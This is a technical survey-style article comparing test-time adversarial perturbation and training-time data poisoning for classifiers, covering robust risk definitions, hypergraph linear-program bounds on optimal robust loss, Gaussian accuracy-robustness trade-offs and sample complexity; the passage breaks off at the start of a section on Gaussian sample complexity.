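# Training-time and test-time adversarial perturbations: the two threat models and the limits each sets for classifiers and sparse regression

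## The two threat models defined

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how learning systems fail under attack and how much they can withstand. An algorithm first fits a model to a set of examples, and the fitted model then makes predictions on new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage. In poisoning, the attacker edits the examples before learning starts, which can change what the model learns. In evasion, or test-time perturbation, the attacker edits an input before it reaches the fitted model, which can change the prediction for that input.

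*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Poisoning attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces the wide interest in test-time attacks to Szegedy and colleagues, who found pairs of images that look the same to a person but get different labels from a classifier. In both threat models, the attacker can change data but not the model's parameters or source code.

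### The learning problems and their symbols

A classification problem has a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers (the features) and y is one of K class labels. The learner receives n independent draws from D and returns a classifier f, a rule that maps any x to a label. The risk of f is its expected loss on a new pair from D. Under the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of error.

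In sparse linear regression, y is a real number equal to a weighted sum of the d features plus noise, and only k of the d unknown weights are nonzero. Often d is larger than n, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Assuming that k is small makes the problem solvable. The learner may want to predict y, estimate the weights, or identify which weights are nonzero (support recovery).

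| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| n | number of training examples |
| d | number of features in an input |
| K | number of classes |
| k | number of nonzero coefficients in a sparse regression |
| v | VC dimension: the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way |
| ε | perturbation radius: the largest distance, in a stated norm, by which one input may move |
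| η | corruption rate: the fraction of training examples that the adversary alters |

The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. For example, rules on a line that predict +1 to the right of some threshold and −1 to the left have v = 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the left of two points +1 and the right one −1.

Notation varies between papers. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses m for the number of examples and n for the dimension, so its √n for test-time attacks is √d in the table's notation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses k for the number of classes. The most confusing symbol is ε, which in much of robust statistics means the fraction of corrupted examples, not a distance.

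### The test-time game

At test time the moves come in this order:

1. The learner trains on clean data and returns f, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Chance draws a pair (x, y) from D.
3. The adversary, who knows f, x and y, picks any x′ within distance ε of x.
4. The model predicts on x′, and the learner pays the loss ℓ(f(x′), y).

The robust risk of f is the expected loss when the adversary plays move 3 as well as possible:

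R_ε(f) = E[ max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ].

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary risk. The optimal robust loss L* is the lowest value that any classifier can reach on a given D, regardless of how the classifier was obtained.

The adversary may change every test input, each by at most ε. What ε allows depends on the norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each feature may change by at most ε; under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the change. For bit strings, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of flipped bits. With 10,000 features, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 allows a change of Euclidean length 1, a hundred times the radius. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the norm ball a threat model, not a theory of what people perceive as similar.

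Step 3 assumes a powerful adversary. Diochnos and colleagues point out that definitions of this kind assume full access to the classifier, the distribution and the true labels, and depend only on whether a harmful x′ exists, however long it would take to find. Real attackers range from white-box (full knowledge of the system) to black-box (queries at most), with grey-box cases between. A guarantee against the all-knowing adversary also holds against every weaker one, but a proof that the all-knowing adversary always wins may not apply to an attacker who can only send queries. A failed attack is also weak evidence of robustness, because any concrete search for x′ may miss a worse perturbation and so gives only a lower bound on the robust risk.

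### When a test-time attack counts as a success

The formula above compares f(x′) with y, the label of the original input. That is one choice of three. Write c(x) for the true label of x. Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature by what the prediction on the perturbed input must differ from:

- the original label, f(x′) ≠ c(x), which they call the corrupted-instance definition;
- the true label of the perturbed point, f(x′) ≠ c(x′), the error-region definition;
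- the model's own earlier prediction, f(x′) ≠ f(x), the prediction-change definition.

All three definitions agree if the model was right on x and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. The second condition is a fair assumption for tiny pixel changes to photographs, but it can fail badly elsewhere. If f is perfect, so that f = c everywhere, no attack can succeed under the error-region definition, since there are no errors to push an input into. Under the other two definitions, the same classifier is vulnerable wherever an input lies close to the true boundary between classes.

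Changing a model's prediction can also take more flips than causing an error. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs made of random bits where the true label is 1 exactly when certain bits all equal 1. Suppose the true label depends on 5 bits, but the learned model predicts 1 only when those 5 and 95 irrelevant bits all equal 1. By their formula, changing the model's prediction takes 50 flipped bits on average, so this bad classifier looks robust by that measure. An adversary who only wants an error needs about 2.5 flips, because turning on whichever of the 5 relevant bits are off makes the true label 1 while the model still predicts 0.

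*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) measures error against the original label but restricts the adversary to consistent attacks, which leave the input's true score unchanged. For a linear classifier with weights ŵ and a linear truth with weights w*, a consistent perturbation must be orthogonal to w*. With noiseless labels, Gaussian features and Euclidean distance, a consistent adversary with radius ε causes exactly the same error as an unrestricted adversary with radius ρε, where ρ is the sine of the angle between ŵ and w*. At 30 degrees, ρ is one half. At zero degrees, consistent attacks cause no errors, but the ordinary robust risk stays positive because an unrestricted adversary can still push inputs near the true boundary across it. Robust risk therefore counts some changes in the correct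 label as model errors.

Robust risk measured against the original label is still the most common quantity in the theory, and "robust risk" without qualification refers to it. Work in the error-region tradition, including that of Mahloujifar and colleagues, bounds a different quantity, so the two sets of bounds are not interchangeable.

### The training-time game

When the adversary acts on the training data, the order changes:

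1. The learner commits to an algorithm and to a sample size n.
2. Chance draws n examples from D, which the learner does not yet see.
3. The adversary inspects all n examples and replaces up to ηn of them with anything at all.
4. The learner trains on the altered set without knowing which examples are false.
5. The model predicts on clean inputs from D, and the learner pays the ordinary risk.

Moves 1 to 4 make up the strong contamination model of robust statistics, which *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) defines in nearly the same way. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) calls it the nasty model, the older name from learning theory, when the task is classification and the adversary can change labels as well as features.

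The training-time budget is the number of examples the adversary may replace. With n = 1,000 and η = 0.05, the adversary may replace up to 50 examples, each with a point any distance away, and must leave the other 950 unchanged. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat both threat models in one paper and express each budget as a distance. At test time, this is the distance from x to x′. At training time, it is the number of examples that differ between the old and new training sets.

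| | Test-time perturbation | Training-time corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the adversary sees | the finished model, the input and its label | the learning algorithm and the whole training set |
| What it may change | every test input | a fraction η of the training examples |
| How the budget counts | distance, at most ε per input | number of examples, at most ηn, at any distance |
| What stays clean | the training set | the test inputs |
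| What the learner pays | robust risk | ordinary risk of the model it learned |

Weaker training-time adversaries have less information or fewer ways to change the data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) orders adversaries by when they must choose their changes. An adaptive adversary looks at the sample first, as in move 3, while an oblivious one must commit before the sample is drawn. Peter Huber's contamination model also requires the bad points to be independent draws from a single distribution that the adversary chooses. A Huber adversary can add points but cannot pick which good ones disappear. This restriction matters even in one dimension. Malicious noise, a model from learning theory, is similar in that the examples to corrupt are chosen at random and the adversary picks what replaces them.

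Other restrictions limit what the adversary's examples may look like. Mahloujifar and colleagues call an adversary plausible if every example it inserts has the correct label. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unbounded attacks, which insert arbitrary points, from bounded attacks, which may move each training example only a limited distance under a norm. Bounded attacks measure distance the same way as test-time attacks, but they change the data before learning.

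The adversary may also aim for either a high overall error rate or, in targeted poisoning, an error on one test input that it already knows. In a backdoor attack, the adversary plants a trigger pattern in the training data and then shows the same pattern to the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training and test data.

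### Adversarial training is a test-time defence

The name "adversarial training" suggests a remedy for poisoned data. It is a defence against test-time perturbation. The training set arrives clean, and the learner itself moves the inputs. Mądry and colleagues start from the robust risk and look for the model parameters θ that minimise it. On a finite sample this becomes

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

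The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the defence. For a neural network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the learner approximates it. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, changing every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. The learner then updates θ on the perturbed inputs, with their original labels, and repeats. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way for handwritten digits that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and another for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 that kept 46%.

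Adversarial training does not check whether the labels are true. If an attacker has already mislabelled some of the training examples, it trains the model to predict the false label throughout the ball around each of them. Zhao notes that, conversely, methods from robust statistics may remove the outliers from a training set without certifying the model's behaviour near a given test input.

### One example, both attacks

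A problem with one feature and two equally likely classes can illustrate both budgets. In class +1 the feature follows N(+1, 1), the normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and in class −1 it follows N(−1, 1). The best classifier predicts +1 when the feature is above zero and −1 when it is below. It misclassifies a positive example when the feature falls more than one standard deviation below its mean, which has probability Φ(−1) = 15.9%, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. By symmetry, the negative class has the same error rate.

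Now suppose a test-time adversary can move each input by up to ε = 0.5, pushing positive examples left and negative ones right. A positive example is now misclassified if it started below 0.5, which is half a standard deviation below its mean, so the error rises to Φ(−0.5) = 30.9%. No other threshold gives a lower error against this adversary.

That figure uses the original label, and the success rate for the same classifier and radius is different under the other two definitions. Under prediction change, it is 24.2%, the probability that an input lies within 0.5 of the threshold. Under the error-region definition, it is exactly zero if a point's true label is whichever class is more likely there, because the classifier predicts that class everywhere.

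For the training-time game, suppose a learner with a very large sample computes the median of each class, puts its threshold midway between the two medians and predicts +1 above it. The adversary replaces 5% of the points in each class. Its best strategy is to delete points below the median and put the replacements far to the right. Each class's median then moves 0.126 to the right, to the point with 55% of the clean distribution's mass to its left, and the threshold moves by the same amount. Test inputs are clean, and the error on them is now 19.1% for positive examples and 13.0% for negative ones, or 16.1% overall.

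Choosing which points to delete accounts for nearly half of that shift. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) describes this choice as the difference between strong and additive contamination. A strong adversary sees the values of the good points before selecting which to discard, while the additive model discards them at random. When points are discarded at random here, the medians move by only 0.066 and the error stays at 15.9% to one decimal place.

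The learner's choice of statistic matters far more. Suppose the learner uses class means instead of class medians, with 500 points per class. A single false point at 10,000 moves the mean of its class by about 20 and the threshold by about 10. The model then predicts −1 for almost every input and is wrong half the time. The adversary can move the threshold any distance by using a larger value. If the learner instead assigns each input to the nearer class mean, one false point near −1,000 in the +1 class and one near +1,000 in the −1 class make the two means swap places, and the error becomes 84.1%.

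*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) gives the general result behind the median's behaviour. For n draws from N(μ, 1) and any η below 1/3, the median of the altered sample lies within a constant times (1/√n + η) of μ with probability at least 95%. This is a sufficient condition, which guarantees that a particular method succeeds. The matching impossibility result shows that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Authors use "fundamental limit" for both kinds of theorem, although a sufficient condition alone leaves open whether another method would succeed under weaker assumptions.

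The figures of 30.9% and 16.1% illustrate the two budgets but do not show which threat is worse in general, because they depend on the choice of ε = 0.5, η = 5% and a learner that uses medians. A test-time shift of 0.008 would also produce an error of 16.1%, and an adversary who could replace about 40% of each class would raise the median rule's error to roughly 31%. The radius ε is in units of the feature and the corruption rate η is a share of the sample, so there is no natural way to convert one into the other.

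## The lowest error a multi-class classifier can reach under test-time attack

Even a learner that knows the distribution exactly and can fit any function may be unable to avoid errors once an adversary can move the inputs. Suppose a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 9 are a distance 3 apart, and the adversary can move each input by up to ε = 2. Some image x̃ lies within 2 of both, so the adversary can turn either picture into x̃. Any label the classifier gives x̃ is wrong for at least one of the two originals. Randomised classifiers face the same conflict. If a classifier answers "4" at x̃ with probability 0.7, it can answer "9" there with probability at most 0.3, so its probabilities of being right on the two pictures under this attack sum to at most 1.

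The optimal robust loss L* is the total error that such conflicts force. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) showed how to compute it for any finite dataset with any number of classes. Earlier work with the same method covered only two classes.

### From conflicts to a linear program

The method treats a finite set of labelled points as if it were the whole distribution. Each point v has a probability p_v, which is 1/n in a dataset of n images. The construction has four steps:

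1. Draw a vertex for every labelled point.
2. Find every set of points that all have different labels and whose ε-neighbourhoods share at least one common location. Join each such set in a hyperedge, which is an edge that may connect more than two vertices. The result is the conflict hypergraph.
3. Record the hyperedges in a matrix B with one row per hyperedge and one column per point. An entry is 1 if the point belongs to the hyperedge and 0 if it does not.
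4. Write q_v for the probability that the classifier labels v correctly when the adversary makes the most harmful allowed change to v.

A hyperedge has at most K points, because no two of them share a label. A single point also counts as a hyperedge, and its row in B is the constraint that q_v cannot exceed 1.

At the location that the points of a hyperedge have in common, the classifier's probabilities for the different labels sum to 1. The values of q within a hyperedge therefore sum to at most 1, and this holds for every classifier. Maximising the overall probability of being right under these constraints gives a linear program:

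1 − L* = max over q of pᵀq, subject to q ≥ 0 and Bq ≤ 1.

Dai and colleagues show that the program gives the exact minimum, not just a bound, by constructing a classifier for any q that meets the constraints. At any location x̃, the classifier assigns each label a probability equal to the largest q among the points with that label whose neighbourhoods contain x̃. The points that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the probabilities sum to at most 1, and any remainder can go to an arbitrary label. Therefore, no classifier has a robust risk below L*, and some classifier reaches it. The theorem assumes the 0–1 loss, a finite set of points, and an adversary who knows the classifier's probabilities but not the outcome of its random draw.

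### The attacker's side of the program

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight z_e on each hyperedge:

minimise the sum of all z_e, subject to z ≥ 0 and Bᵀz ≥ p.

The constraint requires the hyperedges containing a point v to have a total weight of at least p_v. Any z that meets it gives an attack. For each hyperedge e, the adversary picks one location x̃(e) that all points in e can reach. When v is drawn, the adversary moves it to one of the locations x̃(e) whose hyperedge contains v, choosing each with probability at most z_e/p_v. An input at x̃(e) came from one of the points in e, and each point contributes at most z_e to the probability of seeing x̃(e). Any guess at x̃(e) therefore adds at most z_e to the learner's overall probability of success, and summing over hyperedges bounds that probability by the sum of the weights.

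Because the two programs have the same optimum, the adversary could announce the best attack in advance without making it less effective. The dual also identifies examples that no optimal classifier gets right under attack. If an optimal z covers a point v with total weight greater than p_v, then q_v = 0 for every optimal classifier.

### Three classes that conflict in pairs or all together

The multi-class problem can differ from the two-class one with just three equally likely points, each with a different label. If the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, each pair of neighbourhoods meets once ε reaches 1, half the length of a side. All three meet only when ε reaches 2/√3 (about 1.155), the distance from a corner to the centre.

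| Radius | Overlaps | Best values of q | L* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε below 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| ε from 1 to just under 1.155 | each pair, but not all three | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ε of 1.155 or more | all three | any that sum to 1 | 2/3 |

When the neighbourhoods overlap only in pairs, the classifier can use a fair coin at each shared location to choose between the two labels that could have produced it. The matching attack puts weight 1/6 on each pair, for a total of 1/2, and sends each point to its two shared locations equally often. If all three neighbourhoods share a location, the adversary sends every input there, and the classifier can do no better than guess among three labels.

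Analyzing two classes at a time gives an optimal loss of 1/2 for every pair, whether or not the triple overlap exists. Dai and colleagues show how to combine such pairwise losses into a lower bound for the full problem. In this example the bound is 1/2 in both cases, which is exact without the triple overlap but too low with it.

For this example, the paper sets L* to max(p_u, p_v, p_w, 1/2) for pairwise overlap and to max(p_u, p_v, p_w) for triple overlap, but these are the probabilities of being right, so each should be subtracted from 1 to give L*. With equal probabilities, the paper's first formula still gives the correct loss of 1/2, but the second gives 1/3 when the loss is 2/3. Under the corrected formulas, L* differs between pairwise and triple overlap only if every point has a probability below 1/2. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for example, the best classifier always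 predicts the first point's label, and L* is 0.4 in both cases.

Randomisation can lower the loss here too. When three points conflict in pairs, a classifier that must give one fixed label to each location can be right on only one of them, so its loss is at least 2/3, while a randomised classifier can reach 1/2. Fixed-label classifiers always reach L* with two classes but may not with three or more. In that case, finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

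### Computing the bound for images

The hypergraph can be very large. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes of 5,000 training images each, there are about 10³⁷ sets of differently labelled images to consider. Dai and colleagues therefore bound L* above and below by two quantities that are easier to compute.

The lower bound comes from a truncated hypergraph, which keeps only the hyperedges with at most m points. Dropping constraints can only raise the learner's apparent success, so the resulting loss is never above L*. The upper bound generalises the Caro–Wei theorem, which concerns sets of vertices with no edges between them. The method puts the points in random order and keeps each point that comes before all the points it conflicts with. A point with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). The kept points do not conflict with one another, so some fixed-label classifier classifies them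 all correctly. Its loss is an upper bound on L*, and weighting the random order by the solution of the linear program tightens the bound.

For an adversary limited in Euclidean distance, the two bounds nearly met at small radii on the full training sets of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They separated at about ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Larger hyperedges had little effect. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, including the 3 million hyperedges of three images and 10 million of four left the lower bound unchanged. In the three-class image problems, triple overlaps changed the result only once the loss passed about 0.4. Computing time rises steeply with m. At ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, the bound from pairs took about three minutes and the bound from triples nearly three hours, while the computation with sets of four had not finished after a day. Combining two-class losses took five and a half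 minutes but gave a much looser bound.

The difference between 1/2 and 2/3 in the triangle has little practical effect at the radii people usually study, because conflicts are still too rare there for three-way overlaps to raise the minimum error much.

### The distance between L* and trained networks

Dai and colleagues compared L* with the loss of networks trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. One experiment used three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships) with 1,000 images each. At a radius where L* was close to zero, the network's loss on its own training images was not much below 0.6, while guessing among three classes gives 0.67. With all ten classes, the gap between L* and the network's loss was also large at small radii on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

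Networks with a proof of robustness did no better. The best on CIFAR-10 had a loss of 0.6 at ε = 1 and 0.8 at ε = 2, and the best on MNIST had a loss of 0.27 at ε = 1.52 and 0.44 at ε = 2. The paper gives the optimum as 0 in all four cases. That is slightly too low for MNIST at ε = 2, where the paper's own calculation for the digits 1, 4 and 7 gives a loss of 0.0045, but the correction hardly affects the gap between the network's loss and the optimum.

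Two simple explanations failed. Larger networks helped only at the smallest radius tested, ε = 1. Removing training images that even the optimal classifier gets wrong increased the loss, from 0.57 to 0.64 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3.

Those networks date from 2023, and robust accuracy has improved since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a fixed set of four strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ norm keeps 75.28% accuracy when each pixel value may change by up to 8/255, compared with 46% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. Under the Euclidean norm with ε = 0.5, the 20 listed models average 76.36%.

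Both figures can be compared with L*. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of 8/255 in each has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. A Euclidean adversary with ε = 2 can therefore make any change the ℓ∞ adversary can, and Dai and colleagues found L* to be 0 on the training images at that radius. The best listed model still misclassifies 24.7% of attacked test images. Because L* was computed on the training images, the difference combines a failure to fit them with a failure to generalise to new ones.

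### Optimal transport and other losses

The linear program covers finite sets of points. Optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move mass from one distribution to another, gives a form of L* that also covers continuous distributions. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) extend this known form in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*.

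Let μ_i be the probability mass of class i, spread over the space of inputs, so that the K masses sum to 1. The adversary rearranges each μ_i into a new mass μ̃_i. Moves up to a distance ε are free and longer ones are forbidden. At each location the learner does best by naming the class with the most mass there. The chance of being right is then the total size of the smallest mass λ that is everywhere at least as large as each μ̃_i, and the adversary makes it as small as possible:

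1 − L* = min λ(X), subject to μ̃_i ≤ λ for every class i.

Here λ(X) is the total mass of λ on the input space X. This is a generalised barycentre problem, in which λ acts as a common centre towards which the adversary moves the classes. In the triangle with a triple overlap, the adversary puts three masses of 1/3 at one location, and a λ with total mass 1/3 covers them. With only pairwise overlaps, masses of 1/6 from two classes meet at each of three locations, and λ has total mass 1/2. On a finite dataset, the dual of this transport problem is the linear program on the conflict hypergraph.

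Networks usually minimise the cross-entropy, −log v, where v is the probability given to the correct label, rather than the 0–1 loss. Since −log v ≥ 1 − v, L* is a lower bound on the robust cross-entropy, though often a loose one. García Trillos and García Trillos derive the exact minimum for any loss that is convex in the predicted probabilities, under mild conditions on the cost of moving a point. For the cross-entropy and a fixed radius ε, only the objective changes. On a finite dataset, the learner minimises the sum of −p_v log q_v subject to the same constraints, Bq ≤ 1.

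In the triangle, the minimum cross-entropy is log 2 = 0.69 for pairwise overlaps and log 3 = 1.10 for a triple overlap, compared with 0–1 bounds of 0.5 and 0.67. The optimal classifier can also depend on the loss. When points with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 share a location, always predicting the first label minimises the 0–1 loss, but its cross-entropy is infinite because it gives the other two labels probability zero. Predicting the true probabilities minimises the cross-entropy, which is then 0.95.

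The same theorem covers the α-logarithmic losses, which include the 0–1 loss (α = 0) and the cross-entropy (α = 1). It also covers the quadratic loss, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The optimal robust classifier may give some labels a probability of exactly zero under the quadratic loss or an α-logarithmic loss with α < 1, but never when α ≥ 1.

The paper reports two small experiments. The first used three classes of 20 points each in the plane, and the loss rose with ε until it reached the value for a uniform guess among three labels. At ε = 1, the optimal classifiers for the 0–1 loss and the cross-entropy differed by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between classes. The second used 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with both the Euclidean and the ℓ∞ norm. The cross-entropy bounds were higher than the 0–1 bounds, and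 limiting the overlaps to pairs made little difference at small radii, in agreement with Dai and colleagues. For large ℓ∞ radii, the solver did not converge for the cross-entropy, but an intermediate loss with α = 0.75 still gave a valid bound for it that was tighter than the 0–1 bound. The paper reports no trained networks for comparison, so it does not show how large the gap to L* is in the loss that training minimises.

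### Exact answers for two Gaussian classes

For some Gaussian distributions, L* can be calculated from a formula without a dataset. In the one-feature example with means +1 and −1, a shift of ε = 0.5 raised the error to 30.9%, and no other threshold gave a lower error. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) prove in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that no classifier of any kind has a lower error.

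Their theorem takes two classes with means μ and −μ, independent features of variance 1 and a Euclidean adversary with ε below ‖μ‖, the length of μ. The positive class has probability π. The optimal robust classifier predicts +1 when

xᵀμ(1 − ε/‖μ‖) > q/2, where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

The q in this formula measures class imbalance and is unrelated to the q of the linear program. The classifier is the ordinary optimal classifier for a harder problem in which each mean lies ε closer to the origin. L* is the ordinary error of that harder problem, which for equally likely classes is Φ(−(‖μ‖ − ε)). Like the hypergraph theorem, the result shows both that no classifier can have a lower error under attack and that some classifier attains this error.

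The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by a distance ε. If a classifier's error regions are not half-spaces, replacing them with half-spaces of equal probability therefore reduces the errors an adversary can cause. Dobriban and colleagues then show that the two half-spaces form one linear classifier that is no worse than the original, with or without an attack.

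Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a result that covers equally likely classes with any covariance and a wide range of norms, and also study how quickly a classifier trained on data approaches the optimum. One of their examples, with 10,000 independent features and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06, shows how much the choice of norm matters. If every coordinate of μ is 0.06, then ‖μ‖ = 6 and the ordinary error is about one in a billion, but the adversary can cancel the whole mean, so L* is 1/2. If instead μ has a single coordinate equal to 6 and zeros elsewhere, the ordinary error is the same, but the adversary can reduce the mean only to 5.94, so L* stays at roughly one in a billion.

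### When robustness costs accuracy

With equally likely classes and a Euclidean adversary, the formula of Dobriban and colleagues has the same boundary at every ε. One classifier is then best for clean and attacked inputs alike. Imbalance breaks this agreement. Keep the means at +1 and −1 and ε = 0.5, but let only 20% of inputs be positive:

| Threshold for predicting +1 | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
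| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.69, best for clean inputs | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 1.39, best under attack | 13.7% | 18.6% |

The attack makes the classes harder to separate, so the robust classifier relies more on the fact that negatives are common. Always predicting −1 would give an error of 20% in both columns, which is lower than the error of the clean-optimal threshold under attack. With the higher threshold, the error on clean inputs from the rare class rises from 38% to 65%. More data or a larger network cannot avoid this trade-off, because each threshold is already optimal over all classifiers, one for clean inputs and the other for inputs under attack.

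Ordinary classification gets easier as one class becomes more common. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, found that the clean error of the optimal robust classifier can instead rise as the classes move away from balance, before it eventually falls. When the features are independent and the class means have the same size in every coordinate, this happens once ε exceeds half that size. In the one-feature example with ε = 0.7, reducing the share of positives from 50% to 40% lowers the best ordinary error from 15.9% to 15.4% but raises the clean error of the optimal robust classifier from 15.9% to 17.7%.

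A third class can create a trade-off even between equally common classes. Dobriban and colleagues study three Gaussian classes with means on a line and classifiers that divide the line at two thresholds. With means of −2, 0 and 2 and ε = 0.5, the best thresholds for clean inputs are −1 and 1, which give an error of 21.2%. Under attack, the best classifier of this form never predicts the middle class. Its error under attack is 37.8%, whereas keeping the middle class gives an error of at least 41.1%. However, its error on clean inputs is 34.8%, up from 21.2%.

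As the middle class becomes rarer, its region disappears abruptly. If the region is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input out of it, so a narrow region is worse than none. In this example, the region goes from about 2.4 wide to empty when the middle class's share of inputs falls below about 38%.

For three classes, the theorem proves optimality only among classifiers with two thresholds along the line of means. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other classifier does better. They prove this for a much larger family, which includes every classifier that ignores the middle class or keeps its two outer regions more than 2ε apart. They also prove it for all classifiers when the middle class is rare enough, but the equal class shares in this example don't meet that condition. The rest of the conjecture is unproven, so L* might be lower than 37.8%, the error that a known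 classifier attains.

The ℓ∞ norm creates its own trade-off between accuracy on clean data and accuracy under attack. With balanced classes and independent features, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that one classifier can be best at both only if all nonzero coordinates of the mean have the same size and that size is at least ε. Real data would almost never satisfy this. But the loss is small, growing only as ε² when ε is small. For a mean of (2, 1), unit variances and ε = 0.5, the clean error rises from 1.27% to 1.34%.

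Trained networks lose far more clean accuracy when they are made robust. Bunzel compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points, for CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean norm, to 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ∞ ranking has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model of any design.

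Images are not Gaussian, so the ε² result does not show how much of this added error is avoidable for them. Distances between images suggest that much of it is. Dai and colleagues calculated that the average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour in another class is between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on the class. Two Euclidean neighbourhoods of radius 0.5 overlap only if the images are within 1 of each other. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite similar measurements by Yang and colleagues, who concluded that image classes are far enough apart for one classifier to be both accurate and robust.

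### What a finite dataset can establish

All these distances and the near-zero values of L* come from particular images. A dataset contains only some of the images that could occur, so its hypergraph misses every conflict that involves an image outside the dataset.

Estimating L* from a dataset gives, on average, a value no higher than L* on the true distribution. For any fixed classifier, the average robust loss over many random datasets equals its robust risk on the distribution. Choosing the best classifier separately for each dataset can only lower that average.

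The shortfall can reach its maximum. Suppose a sample has 50,000 points from two balanced Gaussian classes, with 3,072 independent features of variance 1 and class means at distance 1 from the origin. At ε = 1 the adversary can make the two classes coincide, so the true L* is 1/2. But two random points are typically about 78 apart, so no neighbourhoods of radius 1 overlap and the linear program returns an L* of 0.

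In low dimensions the points lie closer together and the calculation is more informative. Dai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from each of three Gaussian classes in the plane. At small radii, L* on the sample matched the loss of the natural three-way classifier. They also checked the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST:

| ε | L*, full training set | L*, 1,000 training images per class | L*, 1,000 test images per class |
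| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |

The last two columns are similar, which shows that L* is fairly stable between samples of the same size. The full training set, with about six times as many images, gives a higher value in every row. At ε = 2 the value is more than twice as high, and the table doesn't show how far it would rise with more images.

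Despite this objection, a high L* on a large dataset is good evidence that the distribution itself forces errors, but a value near zero is poor evidence that it forces none. The objection does not affect the gap on training images, because that gap involves no images outside the dataset, and a classifier with almost no robust error on those images provably exists. For new images, nobody knows how much of the best model's 24.7% error is avoidable.

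## How many clean training examples test-time robustness needs

A learner with only n clean examples usually ends up with a classifier f̂ whose robust risk is above the optimum L*:

R_ε(f̂) = L* + excess.

More data can shrink the excess over L*, but not L* itself. The sample complexity of a problem is the number of examples needed to bring the excess below a chosen target, and it depends on what a theorem holds fixed. Robustness multiplies this number by about √d for one simple Gaussian problem, but by at most a constant factor in the worst case over all distributions.

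### A Gaussian problem where robustness costs √d

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, whose inputs follow N(yθ*, σ²I) in d dimensions. The unknown vector θ* has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in absolute value. The noise level σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The adversary can change each coordinate of a test input by at most ε, which is an ℓ∞ constraint.

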